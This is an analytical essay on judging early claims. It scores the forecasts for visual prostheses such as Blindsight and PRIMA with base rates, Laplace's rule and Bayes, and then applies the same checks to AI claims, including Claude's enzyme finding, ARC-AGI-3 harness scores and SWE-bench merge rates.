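With Neuralink's Blindsight there is no human result to check, so the only record to examine is one of promises.

| Date | What happened or what Musk said | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The FDA gave Blindsight its Breakthrough designation | Still not an approval |
| June 2025 | First implants would come in "the next six to 12 months" | The period ended in June 2026 with no announced implant |
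| Early November 2026 | Blindsight was ready "from an engineering standpoint" and was waiting for regulators | No announced implant |
| 3 December 2026 | The first human implant was coming soon | Not yet due |

The June 2025 promise comes from AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*, which found no published report of an implant by 11 October 2026. The November statement comes from Edwards (2026), *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*. zhangguanghua expected the first operation before the end of 2026, partly because Neuralink tends to announce things early and then deliver them. On 4 December, Delgado still described it as something to come.

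A half-year delay is weak evidence about whether the implant will work, because regulators set part of the timetable and most medical devices are late. But it is a reason for forecasters to treat the next date Musk gives as the earliest plausible one. The latest promise has no date, so it can never be proved wrong.

In the absence of results, misleading stories have spread. AI Shift News found that an old clip of Musk's promise had circulated in late September as if it were new, and that a website made to look like a news outlet had invented a story about a blind cat called Kaya. Anyone who searched the news for early successes that month would have found this invented one.

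The boldest claim is that Blindsight will help even people who "have never seen" to see, as Tom's Hardware quotes Musk saying in *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. In 1988, Girvin doubted that stimulation would make people blind from birth see any light. Girvin's evidence was thin, so Musk may be right, but a first implant in someone who lost their sight as an adult would not test the claim.

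Readers can decide now what a first Blindsight result would have to show to be news. If a volunteer saw only spots of light, the result would repeat what Brindley's patient reported in 1968. Many separate phosphenes in stable positions would match the best of the later work. To go beyond it, the volunteer would have to recognise shapes or letters through the camera, without knowing the possible answers, and still be able to do so months later. The announcement will probably lead with the number of electrodes, which is the least informative figure in it.

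### The verdicts

The entries for the cortical implants refer to Orion and the Illinois device unless they name another.

| Check | PRIMA | Cortical implants |
|---|---|---|
| What was observed, and in whom | Strong. 26 of 32 people tested gained at least ten letters at 12 months, and six were missing | Early. A few volunteers recognised letters in laboratories. Blindsight has no human result |
| The limit on detail | Reached. 20/417 without zoom, so the next gain has to come from a new chip | Uncertain. Orion has too few electrodes for print, and the Illinois device may have far fewer useful points than electrodes |
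| Controls and tests | Half passed. The chip causes the new central vision, but nobody has compared it with a magnifier | Weak. Participants mostly chose from small sets of shapes, and no trial has compared the implants with other aids |
| Use at home | Promising. 84% reported reading at least letters, numbers or words, but there is no record of hours of use | Poor for Orion, on the word of two users. Not yet tested for the Illinois device |
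| Whether it will last | Open. Between 37% and 82% of the 38 had a 15-letter gain at three years, counting the three who died in the first year as failures. The maker is well funded, but insurers have not yet agreed to pay | Poor for Orion, which four of six people had removed. Too early for the Illinois device |

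## Turning an early success into a probability

The five checks show where the evidence for an implant is strong or weak. An investor, or a patient wondering whether to wait for a better device, also needs to know how likely the implant is to last. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes are a useful guide. They then find the base rate, the share of those cases that reached a given outcome, and adjust it for whatever makes the new case different.

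### How far earlier programmes got

Other programmes have also tested implants in people. The Boston Retinal Implant Project stimulated volunteers' retinas during short operations. The German Epi-Ret project gave six people an implant for four weeks. A team in Osaka placed electrodes in the wall of the eye behind the retina and followed three people for a year.

The fourth, Bionic Vision Australia, also put its electrodes behind the retina. Lewis and colleagues report that its three volunteers still saw phosphenes after 12 months and had become better at locating a light. Surgery there seems to be safer, but the electrodes are further from the ganglion cells and so need more current.

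| Programme | Phosphenes | Implant kept for six months or more | Approval for sale | Ten years on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brindley | Reported 1968 | Yes | No | No |
| Dobelle | Reported 1974 | From 1975 | No, but sold from 2002 | No |
| NIH | Reported 1996 | No, four months | No | No |
| Boston | Yes, during surgery | No | No | No |
| Optobionics | Doubtful | By 2004 | No | No |
| Argus I and II | 1991, during surgery | 2002 | 2011 | No, about seven and a half |
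| Alpha IMS and AMS | Human trials by 2006 | By 2013 | 2013 | No, about six |
| IRIS II and its forerunner | Human trials by 2006 | By 2016 | 2016 | No, about two |
| Epi-Ret | Yes | No, four weeks | No | No |
| Osaka | Yes | Yes, one year | No | No |
| Bionic Vision Australia | 2012 | 2012 | No | No |
| PRIMA | 2017 | 2017 | 2026 | Not known until 2036 |
| Orion | 2018 | 2018 | No | No |
| Spanish intracortical study | Reported 2021 | Six months | No | No |
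| Illinois device | 2022 | 2022 | No | No |

No programme has reached wide use. The table leaves out some brief experiments and two groups that worked on the optic nerve, none of which led to a product. Projects that failed with little publicity are also easy to miss, so the true base rate is probably lower than the table suggests.

Argus and PRIMA each took nine years to get from their first long-term implant to European approval. Of the two German programmes that had begun human trials by 2006, one took at least seven years and the other at least ten. At PRIMA's pace, a cortical implant first placed in a person in 2027 would reach the market in about 2036.

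### Laplace's rule and PRIMA

European regulators had approved three retinal implants before PRIMA, counting Alpha IMS and Alpha AMS as one. None stayed on sale for ten years. A base rate of 0% would be absurd, because three failures can't show that success is impossible. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, avoids this. It assumes that before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

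probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For PRIMA this gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%.

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With only three real cases, the imaginary ones are two-fifths of the evidence, so the result is fragile. If one of the three implants had lasted, the estimate would be 40%. Counting the two Alpha devices separately lowers it to 17%. Under the same assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the underlying success rate lies between about 1% and 53%.

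The rule also treats the cases as independent, but the three failures probably had causes in common. If they count as only one independent case, the estimate rises to 1/3.

There are good reasons to put PRIMA above 20%. It gives sharper vision than its predecessors and treats a more common disease. Its owner has also raised more than $900 million since 2021, according to Stan, over three times what investors had put into Second Sight by 2019. PRIMA's trial results are weaker evidence than they seem. Every implant in the reference class had results good enough for approval, so only the margin by which PRIMA beat them is new information.

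Other facts lower the estimate. Nobody has compared PRIMA with a good magnifier, insurers have not agreed to pay for it, and PRIMA's previous owner went bankrupt. Reading apps will also have ten more years to improve. About 35% seems fair, but the record does not rule out estimates of 15% or 50%.

A forecaster also has to decide in advance what would count as success. If the company replaced PRIMA with a finer chip in 2031, the product would have lasted less than ten years, but patients would be better off. It makes sense to count replacement by a direct successor as success, as long as the owner still supports people who have the old chip.

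### What a first phosphene is worth

Suppose Neuralink implants Blindsight and the first volunteer sees spots of light. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much that result should change a forecast.

The forecast needs a starting point, or prior. Ten of the programmes in the table first stimulated a person before 2012, and three of them won approval. Laplace's rule gives a similar programme a (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 33%, chance of approval. Multiplying that by the 20% chance that an approved implant stays on sale for ten years gives a prior of about 7%, or odds of 1 to 14.

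The next step is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a signal appears before eventual success than before eventual failure:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Every successful visual prosthesis has to produce phosphenes, so phosphenes precede 100% of successes. They also appeared in at least nine of the ten older programmes, none of which lasted, so they precede about 90% of failures. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9, or 1.11. Observing phosphenes therefore raises the odds of success from 1:14 to 1.11:14, and the probability from 6.7% to 7.4%.

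The absence of phosphenes would be much more informative. If several volunteers saw none, the estimate should fall close to zero, because no visual prosthesis can work without them.

A better signal would be that volunteers still choose to use the implant at home on most days a year after surgery. Suppose this happens before 80% of successes and 10% of failures. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and the probability rises from 7% to 36%. The 80% is a guess because no visual prosthesis has succeeded yet, but the 10% has some support, since few people with the older implants came to rely on them.

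Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. A volunteer who recognises letters must already have seen phosphenes, so the two results are not independent and forecasters should not simply multiply the likelihood ratios.

### Promising findings in the rest of medicine

Three approved implants are so few that it is worth looking at a larger class. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed up 101 articles that leading science journals had published between 1979 and 1983. Each had clearly stated that its finding could lead to a new treatment or a way of preventing disease. By October 2002:

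- 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial
- 19 had led to a trial with a favourable result
- 5 had led to a licensed product
- 1 had come into extensive use

The five licensed products are a fairer comparison for PRIMA than all 101 findings, because most of the findings failed before anyone ran a randomised trial, and PRIMA is already past that point. One of the five products came into extensive use, so Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 29%. The same rule gives 2% for one success in 101, far below the 20% for PRIMA. The 2% would have been a more suitable starting point for Brindley's first patient in 1968.

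The strongest predictor of human testing was an author from industry, and research with such an author reached that stage about eight times as fast. All three retinal implants approved before PRIMA came from companies. But companies choose the projects that already look most promising, so this doesn't show that their involvement makes a device work.

The size of an early result may be a poor guide to later progress. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had not reduced brain damage in animals any more than the ones researchers dropped.

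### The case for optimism from cochlear implants

The best argument against these low numbers is the history of the cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve of deaf people. It was also crude at first, and many experts doubted it.

In 1957 two Frenchmen, Charles Eyriès and André Djourno, placed an electrode on a patient's auditory nerve, according to *William F. House*. William House and John Doyle put the first implant into the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, in 1961 (date from *A Five-Decade Text Mining Analysis of Cochlear Implant Research*). The first device in clinical use had a single channel and could not make speech understandable. When the Australian surgeon Graeme Clark set out to build a better one, colleagues called the idea futile and the operation reckless, according to *From Silence to Sound*. Clark's team implanted its first prototype in 1978.

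The FDA approved a multichannel cochlear implant in 1985. By 2021 or 2022, about a million people had received a cochlear implant, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*.

A forecaster in 1977 who looked only at the record of hearing implants would have found 20 years of work and no device that let deaf people follow speech without lip-reading. Counting past successes would have given a low probability just before the breakthrough. If visual prostheses are following the same path, Argus II and the Alpha implants correspond to the single-channel hearing implants, and their commercial failure is weak evidence about what comes next. In the 2019 article *Artificial Vision*, Pezaris, a researcher in the field, made the same comparison and expected useful artificial vision "in the coming years".

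This argument shows that a run of early failures can end suddenly. It does not show that vision will follow hearing, because speech needs surprisingly few channels. Robert Shannon and colleagues demonstrated this in 1995 by simulating an implant for people with normal hearing. *Effect of spectral degradation on speech intelligibility and cortical representation* describes the method:

1. A computer splits recorded speech into a few bands, from low pitch to high.
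2. It measures how the loudness of each band rises and falls over time.
3. It discards the original sound and makes a hissing noise in each band follow the same rises and falls.
4. It adds the bands together and plays the result to a listener.

Three or four frequency bands are enough for listeners to understand simple sentences in a quiet room, according to *Relative Contributions of Spectral and Temporal Cues to Korean Phoneme Recognition*. Changes in loudness faster than 16 to 20 times a second can also be left out. Much of the meaning of speech lies in how a few broad bands change over time, and listeners can fill in gaps from their knowledge of the language. *Electrical Signal Modeling in Cochlear Implants* reports that people with real implants understood speech no better with more than about eight stimulation sites.

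Pictures require more channels than sound. Pitch runs along a single line, so eight channels can cover it. An image has height as well as width, so eight points in each direction require 64 electrodes. Argus II had 60, and its users could rarely read even short words. Özmert and Arslan put the number needed for acceptable mobility at about 600. In the cortical experiments, volunteers recognised letters traced one point at a time. This is closer to what a cochlear implant does, because it spreads the information over time.

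The early hearing devices were also useful sooner. *Neural Prosthetics*, a review of the engineering, reports that a single channel conveyed rhythm and loudness, which helped people to recognise sounds around them and to lip-read, a skill they already relied on. Most of the Argus II and Orion users interviewed about their daily activities had found no comparable role for their implants.

Even the cochlear implant has limits. Understanding complex speech in background noise takes 30 or more bands. The million people who have received an implant are also a small share of those who might benefit. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* estimates that only 2.5% of profoundly deaf people had one in 2019, and no more than 20% in rich countries. A visual prosthesis could also help many people without reaching most of those who qualify.

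The choice of class changes the forecast for an approved implant such as PRIMA:

| Reference class | Successes | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal implants approved before PRIMA | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| The same, with the three failures counted as one case | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| The three retinal implants plus the cochlear implant | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| The cochlear implant alone | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Licensed products from the 101 promising findings | 1 of 5 | 29% |

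The definition of success varies slightly between estimates, from ten years on sale to extensive use, but four of the five fall between 20 and 33%. The fifth relies on a single case that people remember because it succeeded, so it deserves the least weight. A forecaster could go higher if evidence about PRIMA itself, such as how many hours a day people use it, gives good reason to think it is more like a cochlear implant than like Argus II.

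### How the field's own forecasts turned out

Developers know more about their devices than outsiders do, so a forecaster might prefer to rely on their predictions. The US Department of Energy made the clearest early prediction. In *‘A thousand points of light’ no longer a metaphor* (2002), Sandia National Laboratories announced that the department's retinal project aimed for arrays of 10 by 10 electrodes in the 2002 financial year and 33 by 33 (1,089 electrodes) by 2004. The project sought to enable a blind person to read, move around the house and do basic chores.

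Cornett and Cavuoto (2003) reported in *Department of Energy Retinal Prosthesis Research* that in January 2003 a scientist on the project still hoped to have, within 18 months, a design that could scale to 1,000 electrodes. By autumn 2006 the most advanced model under development had "more than 200" electrodes, according to the project's newsletter, *Envisioning Sight for the Blind*. The department's *Overview of the Artificial Retina Project* records that this model was ready only for preclinical testing when funding ended in the 2011 financial year. The project did contribute to Argus II, a 60-electrode device that reached patients.

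Meeting the target might not have brought the expected benefits. Alpha IMS had 1,500 pixels, but its best measured acuity was only 20/546. The department's forecast was wrong about how quickly engineers could add electrodes, and probably also about how much the extra electrodes would help patients.

Retina Implant's chief executive, Walter Wrobel, made an even less accurate forecast about sales. Healio's *Alpha IMS awarded CE mark in Europe* (2013) quotes him as saying that annual revenue "could be about €1billion". He valued the market at $33 billion over 25 years, at $130,000 per implant. That works out to about 10,000 implants a year, but only 30 people received the company's final model.

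Several other forecasts included dates, which makes them easy to score. Neurotech Reports' *Second Sight retinal prosthesis U.S. Department of Energy (DoE) national labs* reported that Second Sight hoped to have a product within five years, and MedCity News reported when Retina Implant expected approval. The latest forecast, from PRIMA's maker, appears in 凤凰网's *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026).

| When | Forecast | Outcome |
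|---|---|---|
| 2002 | More than 1,000 electrodes by the 2004 financial year | Missed. A design with over 200 had not reached people by 2011 |
| 2004 | Second Sight hoped for a product on the market within five years | About two years late |
| Autumn 2006 | First Argus II patient during 2006, if the FDA agreed | Slightly late. The trial began in 2007 |
| By 2011 | European approval of Retina Implant's device as early as the end of 2011 | About two years late |
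| 2013 | Retina Implant's revenue would overtake its expenses in the coming years | Missed. Shareholders voted to dissolve the company in 2019 |
| June 2025 | First Blindsight implant within six to 12 months | Missed |
| July 2026 | Dozens of PRIMA implants in 2026 and about 200 in 2027 | Open |

The forecasts about approvals and first patients were mostly late by two years or less. Those about electrode numbers and revenue were much less accurate. The sample is small, and some entries were goals or hopes rather than considered predictions, but developers seem more reliable about when the next regulatory step will come than about what the device will do or how well it will sell.

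James Cavuoto, a trade editor, made one of the best early forecasts. In Neurotech Reports' *Waiting for Vision* (2002), he wrote that the schedule was "bound to slip" and that nobody would know how good the vision was, or whether success was "months or decades away", until enough users had reported on it.

The forecast for PRIMA in 2027 is a useful test because it is about sales and has a date. Two hundred implants would be almost three times Second Sight's 2018 sales. If the company gets close to that number with insurers paying, the 35% estimate should rise. If it sells a few dozen, mostly to people who pay for the implant themselves, PRIMA will look more like the three implants before it.

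## Applying the checks to claims about AI

The same checks work on claims about AI and are often easier to carry out. Testing requires no surgery, so researchers can repeat a test within days. A reader can apply the checks in the same order as for an implant, from what people observed to whether anyone relies on the system in practice.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic credited its model Claude with a discovery in biology. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, the company wrote that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes.

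The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) describes how the search worked:

1. Scientists asked Claude to look through a large DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.
2. About 950 agents, which are copies of the model that work through a job on their own, spent 21 hours on the search and gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes.
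3. The agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 that seemed worth a closer look.
4. One agent noticed a long run of repeated DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Further analysis found a partner gene as well.
5. Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments.

The observations are fairly modest. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. The new part was the combination of enzyme, partner gene and repeats, which Anthropic named ART. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the repeats gave rise to distinct short RNA molecules when the virus infected bacteria. The repeats therefore probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. Anthropic's scientists wrote in their technical report that they "have not shown that the RT [the enzyme] is active".

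Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a molecular machine that might turn out to be a new way to edit genes. The link to gene editing is an inference from the layout of the repeats, which resembles part of CRISPR. Amodei also wrote that the machine's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear, a qualification that a headline can easily leave out.

Whether the pattern was new is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that the team had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude. Mestre later told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic's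 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on ART, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its molecular biologists could not see them.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that the company understated how much people guided the search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. In the announcement, the company said its scientists' involvement was limited to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, the first search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

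The technical report is the most specific of the three accounts and probably the best guide. According to it, an agent noticed the repeats by itself, and people then helped work out what it had found. People had also chosen where to look. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

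Biologists also disagree about how much finding such a pattern matters. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports Lucas Harrington's argument that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. But Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance because the AI had done most of it alone. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, found the result "genuinely intriguing".

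Mestre's complaint supports part of Anthropic's claim. If a specialist team thought the same pattern worth years of study, then the agents picked out something of interest from 200,000 enzymes in less than a day. That is good evidence that they can sift a large database well, but it does not show that they can discover how a biological system works.

Anthropic could test whether Mestre's work had leaked into the model by repeating the search with a version trained before the team first shared that work. If the older model also flagged the repeats, a leak could not explain the find, but a miss would be ambiguous because older models are weaker. To measure the effect of expert guidance, outside biologists could give the agents a similar one-paragraph task on another family of enzymes and count how many of the 20 suggestions held up.

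### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that the organisation ARC Prize designed to test reasoning. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's controls and goal by exploring. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's results page lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, dated November 2026. The same model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup, a figure that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

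The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses features built by the model's maker. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories to fit the model's input limit.

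ARC Prize published a full comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

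The effort setting hardly affected the model's performance with the adapter but affected it a great deal with the standard harness, where the model unexpectedly did better with no reasoning than with a little. The most likely explanation is that the model could work out the games but kept losing track of what it had worked out. On games it solved with both setups, the model used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

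OpenAI reported the higher figure at launch, writing in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* errs in the other direction by giving the harness too much credit. The adapter supplied no answers and only let the model keep its own reasoning, as a human player does without trying.

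OpenAI had made this argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should manage with the plain interface, which also gives a consistent comparison between companies. But it accepts that a model's performance with its maker's own memory features is worth measuring separately, and it now publishes both scores.

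Which score to use depends on the question. A customer who can buy the model with its memory features should look at the adapter score, because they can use those features just as a PRIMA patient can use the zoom. Someone comparing models needs the standard score. The choice of score can change the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the results page, with 97.72%, but ahead of it on the standard harness, with 79%, according to Mowshowitz.

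The models themselves must have improved enormously within a few months, because the harness cannot account for all the progress. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, and ARC Prize later recorded 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 is listed at 7.78% in July. If that score was measured without the two OpenAI settings that tripled the model's performance, its score with them would still be only about 23%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September without the adapter.

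There is also good evidence that this was not memorisation. ARC Prize reports its main scores on games it keeps private, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains as a guard against models that have already seen the answers. ARC Prize also counted moves, and with the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels. The human figure is the median among players who finished a level, so it excludes everyone who gave up and, if anything, overstates how well people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, and admits that it was wrong.

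Its designers still do not consider a perfect score proof of general intelligence. Most work lacks the fixed rules and definite end that the games have.

### What a high score measures

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models for construct validity. About half of the tests were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear and agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so many published differences between models could be due to chance.

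The ARC results show that a model's score on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its score on another. ARC-AGI-2 uses static puzzles, while its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. Their scores on the ARC-AGI-3 results page are 72.44% and 2.55%. Part of that gap may come from the harness, which the page does not identify, but someone who knew only the ARC-AGI-2 scores would have thought the two models about equal.

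Software is a better case for asking what a test leaves out, because experts can judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, gives a model real problems from public software projects and runs automatic checks on its solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of some of those projects whether they would accept the AI-written changes. METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the checks. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, which let METR allow for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments.

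The models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again, so this result does not mean that the AI was only half as capable as its score. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a company that counted passing solutions as finished work would have overestimated its output by a factor of two.

On METR's best-known measure, the ranking of models can depend on the success rate chosen. METR records how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In late 2025, it put this "50% time horizon" at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were 27 and 32 minutes respectively, which reversed the ranking. Later models have far longer horizons, but a reader still has to check which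 success rate a figure refers to.

Even 80% may not be enough if one task depends on another. For a job of n steps that must all succeed, and that succeed or fail independently,

chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)ⁿ

An agent that completes each step of a five-step job 80% of the time finishes 33% of jobs, and one that completes each step 50% of the time finishes 3%. Real agents can notice mistakes and go back, so these figures are too low for them. A low success rate also matters much less when results are easy to check. An agent that finds a mathematical proof in half of its attempts is very useful, because a computer can reject the bad proofs. If a person has to spend an afternoon checking each result, the same rate may save no time at all.

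### From more code to more software

Programming is also where researchers have looked hardest for effects on real work, and people's impressions were a poor guide. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Those tools are long out of date. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many programmers did not want to work without AI, which made the results hard to interpret but is a sign that they had come to rely on it.

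Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of relying on self-reports. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If activity rose by the full 180%, each release took about 2.15 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

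*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

These results are more consistent than they seem, because the studies measured different stages of the work. A pull request comes before a release, and the people who review, test and decide what to build may not have become any faster. Each measure also has a weakness. Staff told to double their pull requests can split one change into two. A steady share of reversals suggests that serious errors have not become more common, but it doesn't show whether working code is hard to maintain. Releases may have become larger or better, which a count would miss. Still, the drop from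 180% to 30% is too large to ignore, and the 30% figure is closer to what users get.

Figures for business as a whole show a similar narrowing:

| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% | Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) |
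| US employees who use it daily | 16% | The same survey |
| Companies that report any effect on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) |

The rows come from different groups, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. But within Gallup's survey, fewer than a third of the people who use AI at work do so every day. McKinsey's 37% had not risen since its previous survey, which is surprising given how much the models improved. That figure is the share of companies that saw a financial effect, and the effect may have grown at companies that already had one. Use is also much higher in some industries, with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms using AI.

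Surveys can also blur the difference between trying a tool and adopting it. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run their own analysis. The survey dates from February and March, so the adoption figure may well be higher now. Few people with Argus II used it every day, which is a reason to ask for adoption figures when judging claims about AI.

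### A procedure for reading a new claim

The questions below put these checks into an order that a reader can follow with nothing more than the announcement and a search engine.

| Question | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone observe? | A specific result that outsiders can inspect | A resemblance to something important, or a statement of what might follow |
| How much did people help? | The full prompt and a record of the work | Accounts of the human role that differ |
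| Could the model have seen the answer? | A test that its designers kept back | A public test, or unpublished work that users had shared |
| What was the setup? | The same one for every model, or a score for each | The best score, with no setup named |
| What does a pass allow someone to do? | Experts accept the result as finished work | Only an automatic check accepts it |
| What is the comparison? | The best alternative, on the same task | Chance, or an older model |
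| How often does it fail, and who notices? | Rarely, or a cheap check catches the failures | Often, and each check takes an expert's time |
| Do people use it months later? | Counts of finished work and regular use | Counts of activity, or of people who have tried it |

A claim does not need the better answer to every question. It would be unfair, for instance, to expect one to the last question when a result is only a week old. Readers should just be less confident about the later stages until someone has examined them. Tests built on real jobs, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, can provide some of the missing evidence.

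In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* that Claude had designed protein binders for 14 of 15 targets. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen molecule, which is how many drugs work.

The observation is strong. A binder either attaches to its target or it does not, and two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Adaptyv Bio and Anthropic also released the sequences and measurements, so other scientists can check them. Nobody has released comparable evidence to settle the argument about who first saw the repeats in ART.

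The models worked from a long prompt inside Anthropic's own research software, and an expert's advice in that prompt could explain some of their success. That matters little to a laboratory that can use the same prompt, but more to someone who wants to know what the models could do alone.

Between 22 and 35% of Claude's designs bound, depending on the setup, while Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as typical for the field. Some targets are much harder than others, so a field average is a weaker comparison than results from human designers working on the same 15 targets. Adaptyv Bio judged that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks, which strengthens the comparison, but Claude may have fallen short on others.

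The practical value is easy to estimate. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory has to test

number of designs = log(0.05) / log(1 − success rate)

That is about 18 to 28 designs at the typical rates and 7 to 12 at Claude's, if designs for the same target succeed or fail independently. They probably don't, since most designs for a difficult target will fail, but Claude's rates still reduce the number of designs needed even if the exact numbers are off. Failures are also easy to catch, because laboratories test every design anyway.

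Binding is only an early step towards a drug, which also has to be safe, reach the right tissue and help patients. The result therefore justifies high confidence that Claude can design binders about as well as a specialist, but only a small increase in confidence that new drugs will arrive sooner. Evidence that many laboratories still used Claude for their own targets a year later would increase confidence in faster drug development more than success on another 15 targets would.

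## How far the comparison with AI holds

Checking whether laboratories still use a tool after a year would be reasonable for an implant, but an AI model can be out of date well before then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It had released Fable 5.2 by November. The history of implants may therefore be a poor guide to how long an AI system takes to become useful, though it fits some kinds of AI much better than others.

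### What makes AI faster

| | Visual prostheses | AI models | Effect on AI's delay between demonstration and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the next version | Five years from the first Argus I implant to the Argus II trial | Five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | Much shorter |
| Reaching one more user | Another device and another operation | Another copy of the same software | Much shorter |
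| People who can find faults | 38 in PRIMA's main trial | Millions of users | Shorter for common faults, less so for rare ones |
| Limit on quality | Electrode spacing and the state of the tissue | No known equivalent | Harder to predict |
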